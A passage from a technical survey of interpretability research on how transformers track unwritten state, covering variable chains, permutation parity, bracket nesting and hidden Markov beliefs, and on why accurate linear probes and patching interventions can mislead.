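The result for names is more interesting than the result for digits. In `b=8`, the digit is the right-hand token itself, so a classifier was almost certain to find it there. The name `b` is two tokens earlier, so the model must have copied it to the right-hand side, where it can label the number. The experiment lacks a control that swaps 10 or 26 other components, which would show how much the success depends on the choice of components. Subspace patching also has its own risks.

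The successful classifiers are consistent with the failed probe's result. They predicted one digit or one name at a token where patching had already shown that the model keeps the number, while the failed probe had to predict 26 values at a different token.

### A state spread over many tokens

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model routes information between positions and tracks only the variables that matter for the query, instead of representing the whole program state. The patching supports the claim about routing. But the query comes after the assignments, so the model cannot limit its processing of them to the relevant variables.

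Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activations on lines 1 to 16 can't depend on line 17. In the short program above, the activations on the first five lines are identical whether the query is `#z:` or `#e:`. Patching indicates that, when the query is z, the model uses a copy of the 8 that it has already placed at the `b` in `q=b`. That copy must also be there when the query is e and `q=b` is a distractor. Likewise, the 2 that the model places at the `d` in `e=d` must also be there when the query is z and `e=d` is a distractor. So the model must fetch values for distractors too, at least for the hops that patching can trace.

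The right-hand sides may therefore together hold most of the program state, with no single vector needing to contain all the pairs. One token would hold q with 8, another would hold e with 2, and the query would select the token labelled with its own name. A direct test would be to train a probe at each right-hand side, including on distractor lines, to predict the value of that line's variable. Wu and colleagues looked for digits and names only on lines in the queried chain.

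In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) traced this kind of storage to the weights of a two-layer transformer. Its inputs combine assignments with a sum, as in c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, and it must output the result modulo 59. In the first layer, the token for each assigned number copies the variable name just before it, and the final token copies the names in the sum. In the second layer, the final token uses attention to fetch the numbers with matching names, and a feed-forward block does the addition. Probes could predict the answer after that block but not before it, so the model computes this new value there. The variables' values stay with their own tokens until the final token fetches the ones it needs.

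The missing state might instead be present at the line ends in a form that the probe could not read. The vector has enough room for the state, since it has 512 dimensions and there are only 260 possible pairs of a letter and a digit. But suppose the vector records that b appeared on line 3 and that 8 also appeared on line 3. Together these facts imply that b is 8, but a probe has to match the two line numbers to recover that. A linear probe cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot work out the sign of a product from the signs of its two factors. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that language models link things to their attributes through such order labels.

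The linear encoding of a value can also change from one position to the next. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as "patient" or "brave". While the model processed one character's description, its activations also encoded the previous character's trait, in directions largely unrelated to those for the current one. They found this with a probe that could switch between four sets of weights. Wu and colleagues trained one probe per layer for all line ends. If the encoding of b = 8 depends on how far back that line is, each probe would have had to fit several encodings with one set of weights.

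Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model used some decodable information only for certain questions. It used the previous character's trait to answer questions about the order of characters or conflicts between neighbours. To answer a question such as who the tall person was, it relied only on the activations at that person's own description, even though the answer was also linearly decodable at the next character's description.

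### Why the model prepares values before the query

The token after a right-hand side is always a newline, so fetching a number at the right-hand side doesn't help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two ways training can produce features that don't help with the next token. In pre-caching, an error at a later token sends a training signal back through attention to the earlier token it read from, so the model learns to store information there that is useful later. In circuit sharing, a calculation that helps at one position also runs at others, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

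Both could apply in the chains. Answering the query requires the right-hand sides to store labelled numbers, and the same weights that look up a variable in the query can look it up in an assignment.

Rofin and colleagues showed that pre-caching was essential for one of their toy tasks. The model read random tokens and then had to produce the ones that had most often followed the token A. In a simple solution, the first layer marks every token that follows an A, and the second layer counts the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next random token. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the training signal from later tokens to earlier ones, two-layer models could not learn the task. Labelling a number with its variable's name, so that the model can find it from a later token, is very similar to marking the tokens that follow an A.

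*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers another possibility, called breadcrumbs, in which the features that help with the next token also happen to be useful later. Its experiments suggest that breadcrumbs account for most of what GPT-2 prepares and that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. Breadcrumbs probably don't explain the numbers at the right-hand sides, because the next token there is always the same.

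None of this requires the model to collect the whole state at the end of each line. The model can read the right-hand sides directly at later tokens, and the token after the newline is just the next variable name. Even the choice of right-hand variable in a new line depends on the lengths of the chains, not their digits.

### Boxes instead of variables

Tang and colleagues asked a similar question about pretrained models, including CodeLlama-13B. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last token, linear probes for the location of each mentioned object, regardless of which box the query named, stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%).

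Here the model has already seen the query, so it can select the relevant box. To test whether it had tracked each box's contents before the query, Tang and colleagues probed at the box number in each operation for the contents of that box so far. The probes were 88% accurate on mentioned objects, but mainly because most objects are not in any given box. Only 13% of the objects the probes predicted to be in the box were there, and the probes detected only 29% of the objects that were in it. At the last token of the prompt, these figures were 57% and 63%.

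Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel once the query appears, without updating a state along the way. This could work for boxes because each operation names both the object and the box, whereas `z=q` does not mention the 8. As with the chains, the probes cannot rule out a running state in some other form. CodeLlama-13B also got most of these questions wrong, so it may have had no correct state to find. But Llama-3.1-70B was considerably more accurate and showed the same pattern.

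Their probes on CodeLlama-13B could read that an object had been removed both at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing this information at the name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. So the information was present at the box number, but the model did not use it there to leave out the object.

If the model marks the object as removed without regard to the box, an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 should make it omit a hat that is actually in Box 3. This happened in 84% of such prompts with CodeLlama-13B and 49% with Llama-3.1-70B. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark in those cases, the missing object returned in 66% and 59% of them, respectively.

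## Permutations and their sign: tracking a state that is never written down

In the chains of assignments, each variable kept the first value it received, and the answer was always a digit from the prompt. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that read a list of rearrangements and had to give the current order of the items after each one, though that order never appeared in their input.

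### Why swapping variables composes permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of things. The Python line `a, b = b, a` swaps the values of `a` and `b`, whatever they are, so it permutes the contents of the variables. A program made of such lines applies one permutation after another. Their combined effect is also a permutation, called their composition.

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
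b, c = c, b
```

After the first swap, the variables hold (2, 1, 3). After the second, they hold (2, 3, 1). Doing the swaps in the opposite order would give (3, 1, 2), so order matters.

A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. Different sequences of swaps can produce the same arrangement, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. For example, two or four swaps can produce (2, 3, 1), but three cannot. This property is called the permutation's parity, or its sign, which is +1 for even and −1 for odd. The sign does not depend on whether the values are positive or negative, so the program above would still have sign +1 if the variables held −1, −2 and −3.

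Three objects have six possible orders. Three of these, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), are even, and the rest are odd. Knowing the parity halves the options, from six to three, or from 120 to 60 with five objects. Parity is easier to find than the full order because it depends only on how many of the permutations applied are odd, not on the order they are applied in.

The parity of two composed permutations is the exclusive or of their parities, so parity can be used to test linear probes in the same way as the sign of a product. If an activation were only a sum of separate contributions from 100 random permutations, no linear probe could predict the parity of their composition with more than about 54% accuracy. A probe that reads parity accurately after many permutations is therefore good evidence that the model computed it.

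### Two ways to compose a hundred permutations

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects, and another million for five objects. They used 90% of each set for training and the rest for analysis. For most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on general text, to output the current order of the objects after every permutation.

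The obvious method is to update the order one permutation at a time, but if each update took one layer, a 12-layer model could track only about a dozen permutations. Models that write down intermediate states avoid this limit. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested a model trained to write out the variables after every line of Python. On programs that permute five variables, its final state was right 90% of the time after 128 steps when Rahmani supplied the correct next line at each step. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on similar problems. The models that wrote out their working solved every length tested, while those that did not failed once the sequence became too long for their depth.

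Li and colleagues found evidence for two methods that fit within a fixed number of layers. One, the associative algorithm, works because permutations can be grouped freely as long as they stay in order, so p₁p₂p₃p₄ = (p₁p₂)(p₃p₄). After one layer, each token holds the composition of the last two permutations, and after two layers, the last four. The number doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Sanford and colleagues found the same doubling for lookups.

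The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity of the current order at every token within a few early layers. It then uses doubling to find the rest of the answer. With three objects, this means choosing among the three orders that have that parity.

Under both algorithms, a linear probe for the full order should succeed on about twice as many positions with each layer. In a sequence of 100 permutations, that would be about 8% of positions after three layers and 64% after six. But under the parity-associative algorithm, a parity probe should reach 100% accuracy early and stay there. Under the associative algorithm, it should improve together with the probe for the full order or, if the model does not encode parity linearly, stay at chance.

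### Replacing the start of a sequence

To see which activations the model relies on, Li and colleagues took pairs of sequences that differ only in the first permutation. They ran the model on one sequence and, at a chosen layer, replaced the activations of every token up to some position with those from the other run. They call this prefix patching. Its effect is

(D_patched − D_original) / (D_donor − D_original),

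where D is the log-probability of the donor's answer minus that of the original answer. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the donor's preference completely.

Suppose the associative algorithm composes eight permutations. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at token 1, so replacing that token is enough. After layer 1, the last token's answer depends on p₁ via token 2, which holds p₁p₂. After layer 2, it depends on p₁ via token 4, and after layer 3 the last token holds the whole composition. The prefix that must be replaced therefore grows from one token to two, then four, then eight.

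The parity-associative algorithm predicts the same pattern if both sequences end in orders of the same parity. After the early layers, the last token already holds the original run's parity, so if the parities differ, patching earlier tokens can change the rest of the answer but not its parity. Averaged over both kinds of sequence pair, the patching map should have a middle region where the effect is about half.

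| Measurement | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the full order | Success doubles with each layer | Success doubles with each layer |
| Probe for parity | Improves with the full order, or stays at chance | Perfect from an early layer |
| Patching, same parity | Required prefix doubles with each layer | Required prefix doubles with each layer |
| Patching, opposite parity | Required prefix doubles with each layer | After the early layers, only replacing the last token as well restores the answer |

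### What the probes and patches found

The trained models fell into two groups that matched these predictions, for three objects and for five. Every model that matched the associative or parity-associative algorithm on probing matched the same algorithm on patching. In every model, the probe for the full order improved roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues trained ten probes on different subsets of the three-object data, and the standard deviation of the probes' accuracies was below 0.001 at every layer.

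In the parity-associative models, parity became decodable early. At around layer 2, probes for the full order assigned a probability of one third to the right answer, compared with one sixth for guessing among all six orders. Parity alone would give one third, because it narrows the six orders to three.

The model has to output the current order at that token, so the order must be easy to read from the last layer. Probe accuracy there is therefore weaker evidence of how the model gets the answer than the accuracy of probes on earlier layers, or of probes for parity, which the model never has to output separately.

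In some associative models, a linear probe could not decode parity at any layer, even though it could decode the full order at the end. The order determines parity, so the information was present, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. Similarly, a linear probe cannot read the sign of a product when the signs of its two factors are encoded separately.

*PermuFormer* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model trained on several tasks about permutations. A linear probe could immediately decode how many pairs of elements were out of order. A permutation's parity is whether that number is odd or even, but parity became linearly decodable only when the model was generating what the paper calls witness tokens. A linear probe can't read parity from a direction that encodes the count, because odd and even numbers alternate along it. *PermuFormer* also notes that the earlier activations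 might encode parity nonlinearly.

### Whether the model uses the parity it computes

Patching gives good evidence that the parity-associative models use parity. When the donor and original runs had opposite parities, Li and colleagues found that patching a prefix in the earliest layers gave answers with the donor's parity. Once the model had computed parity, at around layers 3 to 5, the same kind of patch gave answers with the original run's parity, although it still moved other aspects of the answer towards the donor's answer. So the final answer takes its parity from activations outside the replaced prefix, as would happen if the last token already held the parity. In associative models, the doubling pattern was the same whether the two runs' parities matched or differed, so there was no sign of a separate parity step.

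Some early attention heads in the parity-associative models attend mostly to odd permutations, which could help the model count them and so determine the parity. Li and colleagues measured the share of sequence lengths at which each head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the top two heads scored 90.1% and 86.4% in a parity-associative model, while no head scored above 3.3% in an associative one. But attention weights alone don't show that the model uses these heads to compute parity.

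The two parts of the answer were also geometrically separate in the parity-associative models. For three objects, the six orders formed a triangular prism in the activations near the final layer. Parity varied along the prism's length, and each of the three long edges joined one even order to one odd order. These pairings differed between models.

This suggests a more direct test, which Li and colleagues did not run. The test would patch only the probe's parity direction at the last token. If later layers use that direction, the answer should change to the order at the other end of the same edge. The existing patches replace whole activations, so they show that the model uses parity but not that it gets parity from the probe's direction.

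Li and colleagues also used zero-ablation, which replaces activations with vectors of zeros. They deleted one token's activation at a time, except for the final token's, which holds the accumulated answer. In the early layers, almost any deletion damaged the answer. In deeper layers, the tokens that mattered were further apart, and in the last layers no single deletion mattered. The deeper the layer, the longer the stretch they could delete just before the final token without damaging the answer. Both results fit doubling, but they were the same for both kinds of model, so they don't test whether the model uses parity.

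Jiang tested whether models use the state by erasing it. The models were small four-layer networks that composed permutations of three objects. Deleting one probe direction reduced their accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then trained and deleted probes one after another, removing about 96 of 128 dimensions in the transformer, until a new probe performed close to chance. This reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by 97%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by 4%. However, Jiang erased the state at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. Making the answer unreadable there is almost bound to ruin the output, so the result is weak evidence about how the model uses intermediate states.

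### What decides which method a model learns

Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one algorithm to the other. Model size made little difference, but architecture and starting weights mattered. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

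Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity alone went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia models. Models first trained to predict text made from the six permutation tokens, in which some tokens tended to appear together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random tokens had no effect. Starting with short sequences did not consistently produce either algorithm, as two of the five GPT-2 models trained this way learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

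Associative models learned faster and usually generalized better to sequences longer than those in training. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the full order dropped at shorter lengths than accuracy on parity, which is further evidence that these models compute the two separately.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary language models. In a version that used instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", the pretrained Pythia model looked parity-associative and the one trained from random weights looked more associative, the reverse of the earlier result. Li and colleagues also trained their models to output the order after every permutation, which rewards them for keeping track of it. Tang and colleagues found no such running state when pretrained models were given text about objects moving between boxes.

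### An account status that the text never states

A 2026 experiment posted on LessWrong looked for an unwritten state in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, without training it on the task. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions in which an agent logs in and out of an account. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. The third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count to know whether the account is locked.

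After each event, a linear probe predicted which of six states the session was in, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". It was right 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would score 20%, and a classifier that saw only the transcript scored 76.9%. When the state depended on the order of events, the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%. The activations must therefore contain some information about order, but perhaps only whether the last relevant event was a login or a logout.

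Two other controls checked the probe itself. Probes on an untrained network did much worse. Probes trained on arbitrary labels tied to the wording of the transcripts showed that some of the accuracy in early layers came from the probes memorising templates. The main results therefore come from layer 18, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

The probe failed where the state depended on counting. In the order-dependent cases, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked" with only 50.8% accuracy, and no layer did meaningfully better. In a second set of sessions that began by stating the rules, accuracy rose only to 56%. Accuracy on "two failures" also fell from 82% immediately after a failed login to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns, as the probe increasingly labeled this state "locked". The probe may have learned that longer sessions are more likely to be locked, which it could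 do even if the model did not represent the account's state.

To test whether the model encoded a wrong count, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the activations encoded a specific wrong count, both probes should usually give the same one. They agreed in only 34% of the cases where the original probe was wrong, which suggests that their outputs in those cases were guesses. This is evidence against a linearly readable wrong count, but the model could still encode a count in another form.

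The experiment did not test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, because the model only read the sessions and nobody changed its activations. The experimenters had planned to offer the model a task that required writing to the account and see whether the probe could predict when the model would break the rules, but they dropped the plan after finding that the probe's errors were mostly guesses.

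## Brackets and hidden Markov models: accurate probes tested by intervention

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets and used probes to recover three facts about the nesting. To test whether the models used these facts, they interfered with the models' representation of each one and checked whether the answers got worse.

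### Depth, distance and the top of the stack

Brackets nest like blocks of code, so the bracket opened last must close first. In `([{}])`, the depth (the number of open brackets) after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. After `([` it is `[`, so the next closing bracket has to be `]`. Tree distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the nesting forms.

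The basic models had two layers with one attention head each, and their strings used 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Sharma and colleagues scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The models chose the right type 98.2 to 100% of the time.

The depth probe was a linear regression on the residual stream after the second layer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. The distance probe was a linear map trained so that the straight-line distance between two mapped activations would match their tree distance. Tree distance was only weakly present in the activations, since the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance and an R² of −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average.

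To identify the top of the stack, Sharma and colleagues mainly read the model's attention weights, which requires no training. At a closing bracket, the second layer put at least about 98% of its attention on the matching opener, compared with 1.3% if attention were spread evenly. They also trained a linear probe on the residual stream, and it identified the top of the stack every time, even in strings longer or more deeply nested than those in training.

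### Removing what the probes found

To remove a probe's directions, Sharma and colleagues replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − αPh,

where P projects onto the r directions in question and α sets the strength. With α = 1, nothing along those directions remains. As a baseline, they removed r random directions instead.

Removing the depth directions caused no loss of accuracy on harder versions of the task, where the depth probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. Removing a few of the tree-distance probe's directions from the 64-dimensional activations had almost no effect, while removing random directions hurt performance a lot.

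| Directions removed | Fall in accuracy, probe's directions | Fall in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The results for the top of the stack were different. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention from each closing bracket to its opener, accuracy on the harder versions fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. The models clearly use the attention to the opener to choose the closing bracket.

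The negative result for depth is limited because the score covers only the type of closing bracket, which depends on the opener's type and not on its depth. Depth matters for other predictions, such as whether the string can end or whether it has reached its maximum depth and must close a bracket. The probes also read activations from the final block, after the attention step that finds the opener, so removing a direction there cannot disturb that step.

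Another test suggests that the probes' directions play a part in the model's attention to the opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much attention one token pays to another. Attention to the opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions they removed. They compared this drop with the weak effects in the residual stream, but not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, so it may not be specific to depth or distance.

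With a single type of bracket, depth is enough to determine whether a closing bracket is legal, since it is legal whenever the depth is above zero. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) found that linear probes could read depth from transformers trained on such strings, while accuracy on control tasks was near chance. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removed the main direction of a depth probe, and the model's sequence accuracy fell to nearly zero. The table above is a reason to compare this drop with the effect of removing random directions before concluding that the model uses depth in particular.

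### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

A failed ablation may also mean that the model uses the variable but the probe found the wrong direction for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different directions, and accuracy alone doesn't show which of these the model uses, if any. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, features' alignment with the truth probe correlated only weakly with their effect on the model (rank correlation 0.10). *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing the probes' directions from models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes had about as little effect as removing random directions.

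Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way this happens. An ordinary least-squares probe picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. A ridge probe also pays a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If we describe activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, the weight on each component is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

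where n is the number of examples and λ = 0 gives the least-squares probe. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get a huge weight, because the formula divides by its tiny variance.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, x and y, and the model's output depends only on x. The probe's target has variance 1. x has variance 4 and covariance 1.8 with the target, while y has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.002 with the target. So x accounts for 81% of the target's variance and y for 4%. The least-squares weights are 1.8/4 = 0.45 for x and 0.002/0.0001 = 20 for y, so the probe points almost exactly along y.

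Suppose we patch along the probe's direction from a donor whose x is 4 higher and whose y is 0.02 higher, which is two standard deviations for each.

| | Least squares | Ridge with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on x | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Weight on y | 20 | 0.02 |
| R² | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Share of the difference in x that the patch transfers | 0.06% | 99.8% |

Patching along the least-squares probe's direction hardly changes the number the model uses. Adding a modest regularization penalty to the fit lowers the probe's R² by four points, but patching along the new direction does change that number.

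The small covariance between y and the target can arise by chance. If a component is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a sample of n examples is typically about σ_y σ_f / √n, where σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The component's least-squares weight is then about σ_f / (σ_y √n), which grows without limit as σ_y shrinks. An activation with thousands of dimensions has many such components.

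### Beliefs and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this first on a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state an observer can't see. At each step the state may change, and the process emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities, together called a belief, after every symbol. Like the value of a variable halfway through a program, the belief never appears in the text.

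Emneby and colleagues used a four-layer transformer that Shai and colleagues had already trained on a process with three hidden states. They fitted probes for the belief over these states. They then steered the activations so that the probe would output a chosen belief, and compared the model's prediction with the prediction that follows from that belief.

The second test used Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, and the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", and the probes read the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. Emneby and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's activation, then checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to that person's birth decade.

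They used distributed alignment search (DAS) as a reference. DAS trains a direction or subspace on the results of interventions instead of on prediction accuracy. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Model | Method | Probe's error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
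| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth years | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both models, the least-squares probe was the most accurate but the least useful for changing the output. For birth years, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, so the typical miss was about 2.7 decades instead of 3.7. Even the better direction therefore gave only partial control.

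Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably expose the problem. It did for birth years, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. On the hidden Markov model, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, but steering with it had no effect. A probe can rely on a correlation that holds in new data even if the model never uses the probe's direction.

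High-variance directions aren't always the right ones. The best ridge probe for birth years largely ignored the component with the highest variance, about 25,570, while the variance along the probe's own direction was 3.8. Adding regularization doesn't guarantee the right direction either. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best under intervention, and too large a penalty made the interventions worse again. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, and they leave classifiers, which are more common, to future work.

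The same mechanism could have affected the bracket study. Its depth probe was a ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 1, which is weak for tens of thousands of activations. If the probe pointed along directions in which the activations hardly vary, removing those directions would have had no effect, even if the model used depth information from other directions in the same vector. Sharma and colleagues tried penalties up to 1,000 when they measured the probe's accuracy, but the results for birth years suggest that the ablation should also be repeated across that range.

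### When replacing the whole vector fails too

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, also worked with hidden Markov models, but gave the sequences to ordinary pretrained models as prompts. Their probes keep only each activation's leading principal components, discarding the low-variance directions that distort least-squares fits, and then apply ridge regression.

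They compared three patches: one replaces the whole vector at a token, one replaces only the leading components, and one makes the smallest change that makes the probe read the donor's belief. In Qwen-3-1.7B, all three moved the prediction towards the donor's at later layers. None of them did at layers 0 to 2 in sequences where the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, although the probe already read the belief well there. The patches changed a single token position, so later layers could still gather the original history from the other positions.

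The model's use of a statistic also depended on the task. Linear probes could easily read the prediction made from the latest symbol alone, both in these slow, noisy sequences and in ones where the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. Patching that prediction had almost no effect in the slow sequences and a strong effect in the others. But in those other sequences, it is almost the same as the prediction from the full belief, so the strong effect doesn't show which of the two the model uses.

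A probe on OLMo-2-1B, a small model that did poorly on the task, had a high R² for the belief, but no intervention worked, even replacing the whole vector. A wrong probe direction can't explain that failure, since the whole vector includes every direction. Dai and colleagues judged each patch by whether the model gave the best prediction for the donor's belief. Replacing the vector after the last layer reproduces the model's own prediction for the donor sequence, so a patch there can fail only if that prediction was already wrong. Most likely, the information is present in OLMo but the model fails to turn it into a good prediction.

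### Copies and counterweights

Ablating a direction can fail to impair a model's performance even when the direction is right and the model uses it, because the same information may reach the output another way. Sharma and colleagues trained four transformers to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of the models to chance. The fourth also got information about the subject through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers.

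Other components can also make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across ordinary text when single attention heads were removed, though it was incomplete and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no other part of the model needs to switch on after the damage. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.4 for every point the first one adds, which leaves 6. If we delete the first neuron, the score falls by 6 rather than 10, because the later neuron no longer subtracts 4. Ahmad and colleagues call the later neuron a counterweight.

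Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably, including 52 that were counterweights. The responses were roughly linear, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped.

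Their work also shows that setting a neuron to zero isn't the same as removing its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 5 for false ones. Setting it to 4 removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 makes every statement look more strongly true than any statement normally does. The formula h′ = h − αPh also sets coordinates to zero instead of to their average, so some of the damage from random directions in the bracket study may come from this shift.

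### Effects through paths the model does not normally use

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can change the output without showing what the model normally does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a particular task. These vectors were much larger than the natural changes in activations, so the paper compared them with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, and the others had at most 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, but three comparison vectors had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665.

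A further check reassigned the output labels to different answers without changing the task. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse when the labels changed. This is evidence that the steering vector did not recreate the model's natural representation of the task, even in Llama, where the effect depended on the vector's direction.

Subspace patching can mislead even though it uses differences that occur between real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The input x produces three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, the output equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

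If the input is 3 and the donor input is 9, the hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3) and (9, 0, 9). Suppose we patch along the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch adds 3 to both h₁ and h₂. The result is (6, 3, 3), and the output is 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch doesn't change h₃, the only number that carries the input to the output in normal operation.

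Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that carried the order of the two names, first in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, so a value above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

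| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. Patching the whole vector slightly strengthened the right answer, so the block as a whole wasn't passing on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues could still find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three patches worked.

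In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu (not the Wu who studied chains of assignments), Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that removing the disconnected part can make even a good direction fail and look like an illusion. In the toy network, h₃ is the obviously correct direction. A change in h₃ can be split into a part that doesn't affect the output and a part that does, and patching only the second part gives 20% of the full effect. With the inputs above, the output would be 4.2 instead of 9.

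Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2, because the patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer their own measure because several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

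The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. The reply repeated the experiment on names and also found that the feed-forward block carried hardly any information about the order, while patches in the residual stream changed the answer about 70% of the time. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it. This is somewhat reassuring about the successful subspace swaps in the chains of assignments, which replaced parts of the residual stream.

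### Activations outside their normal range

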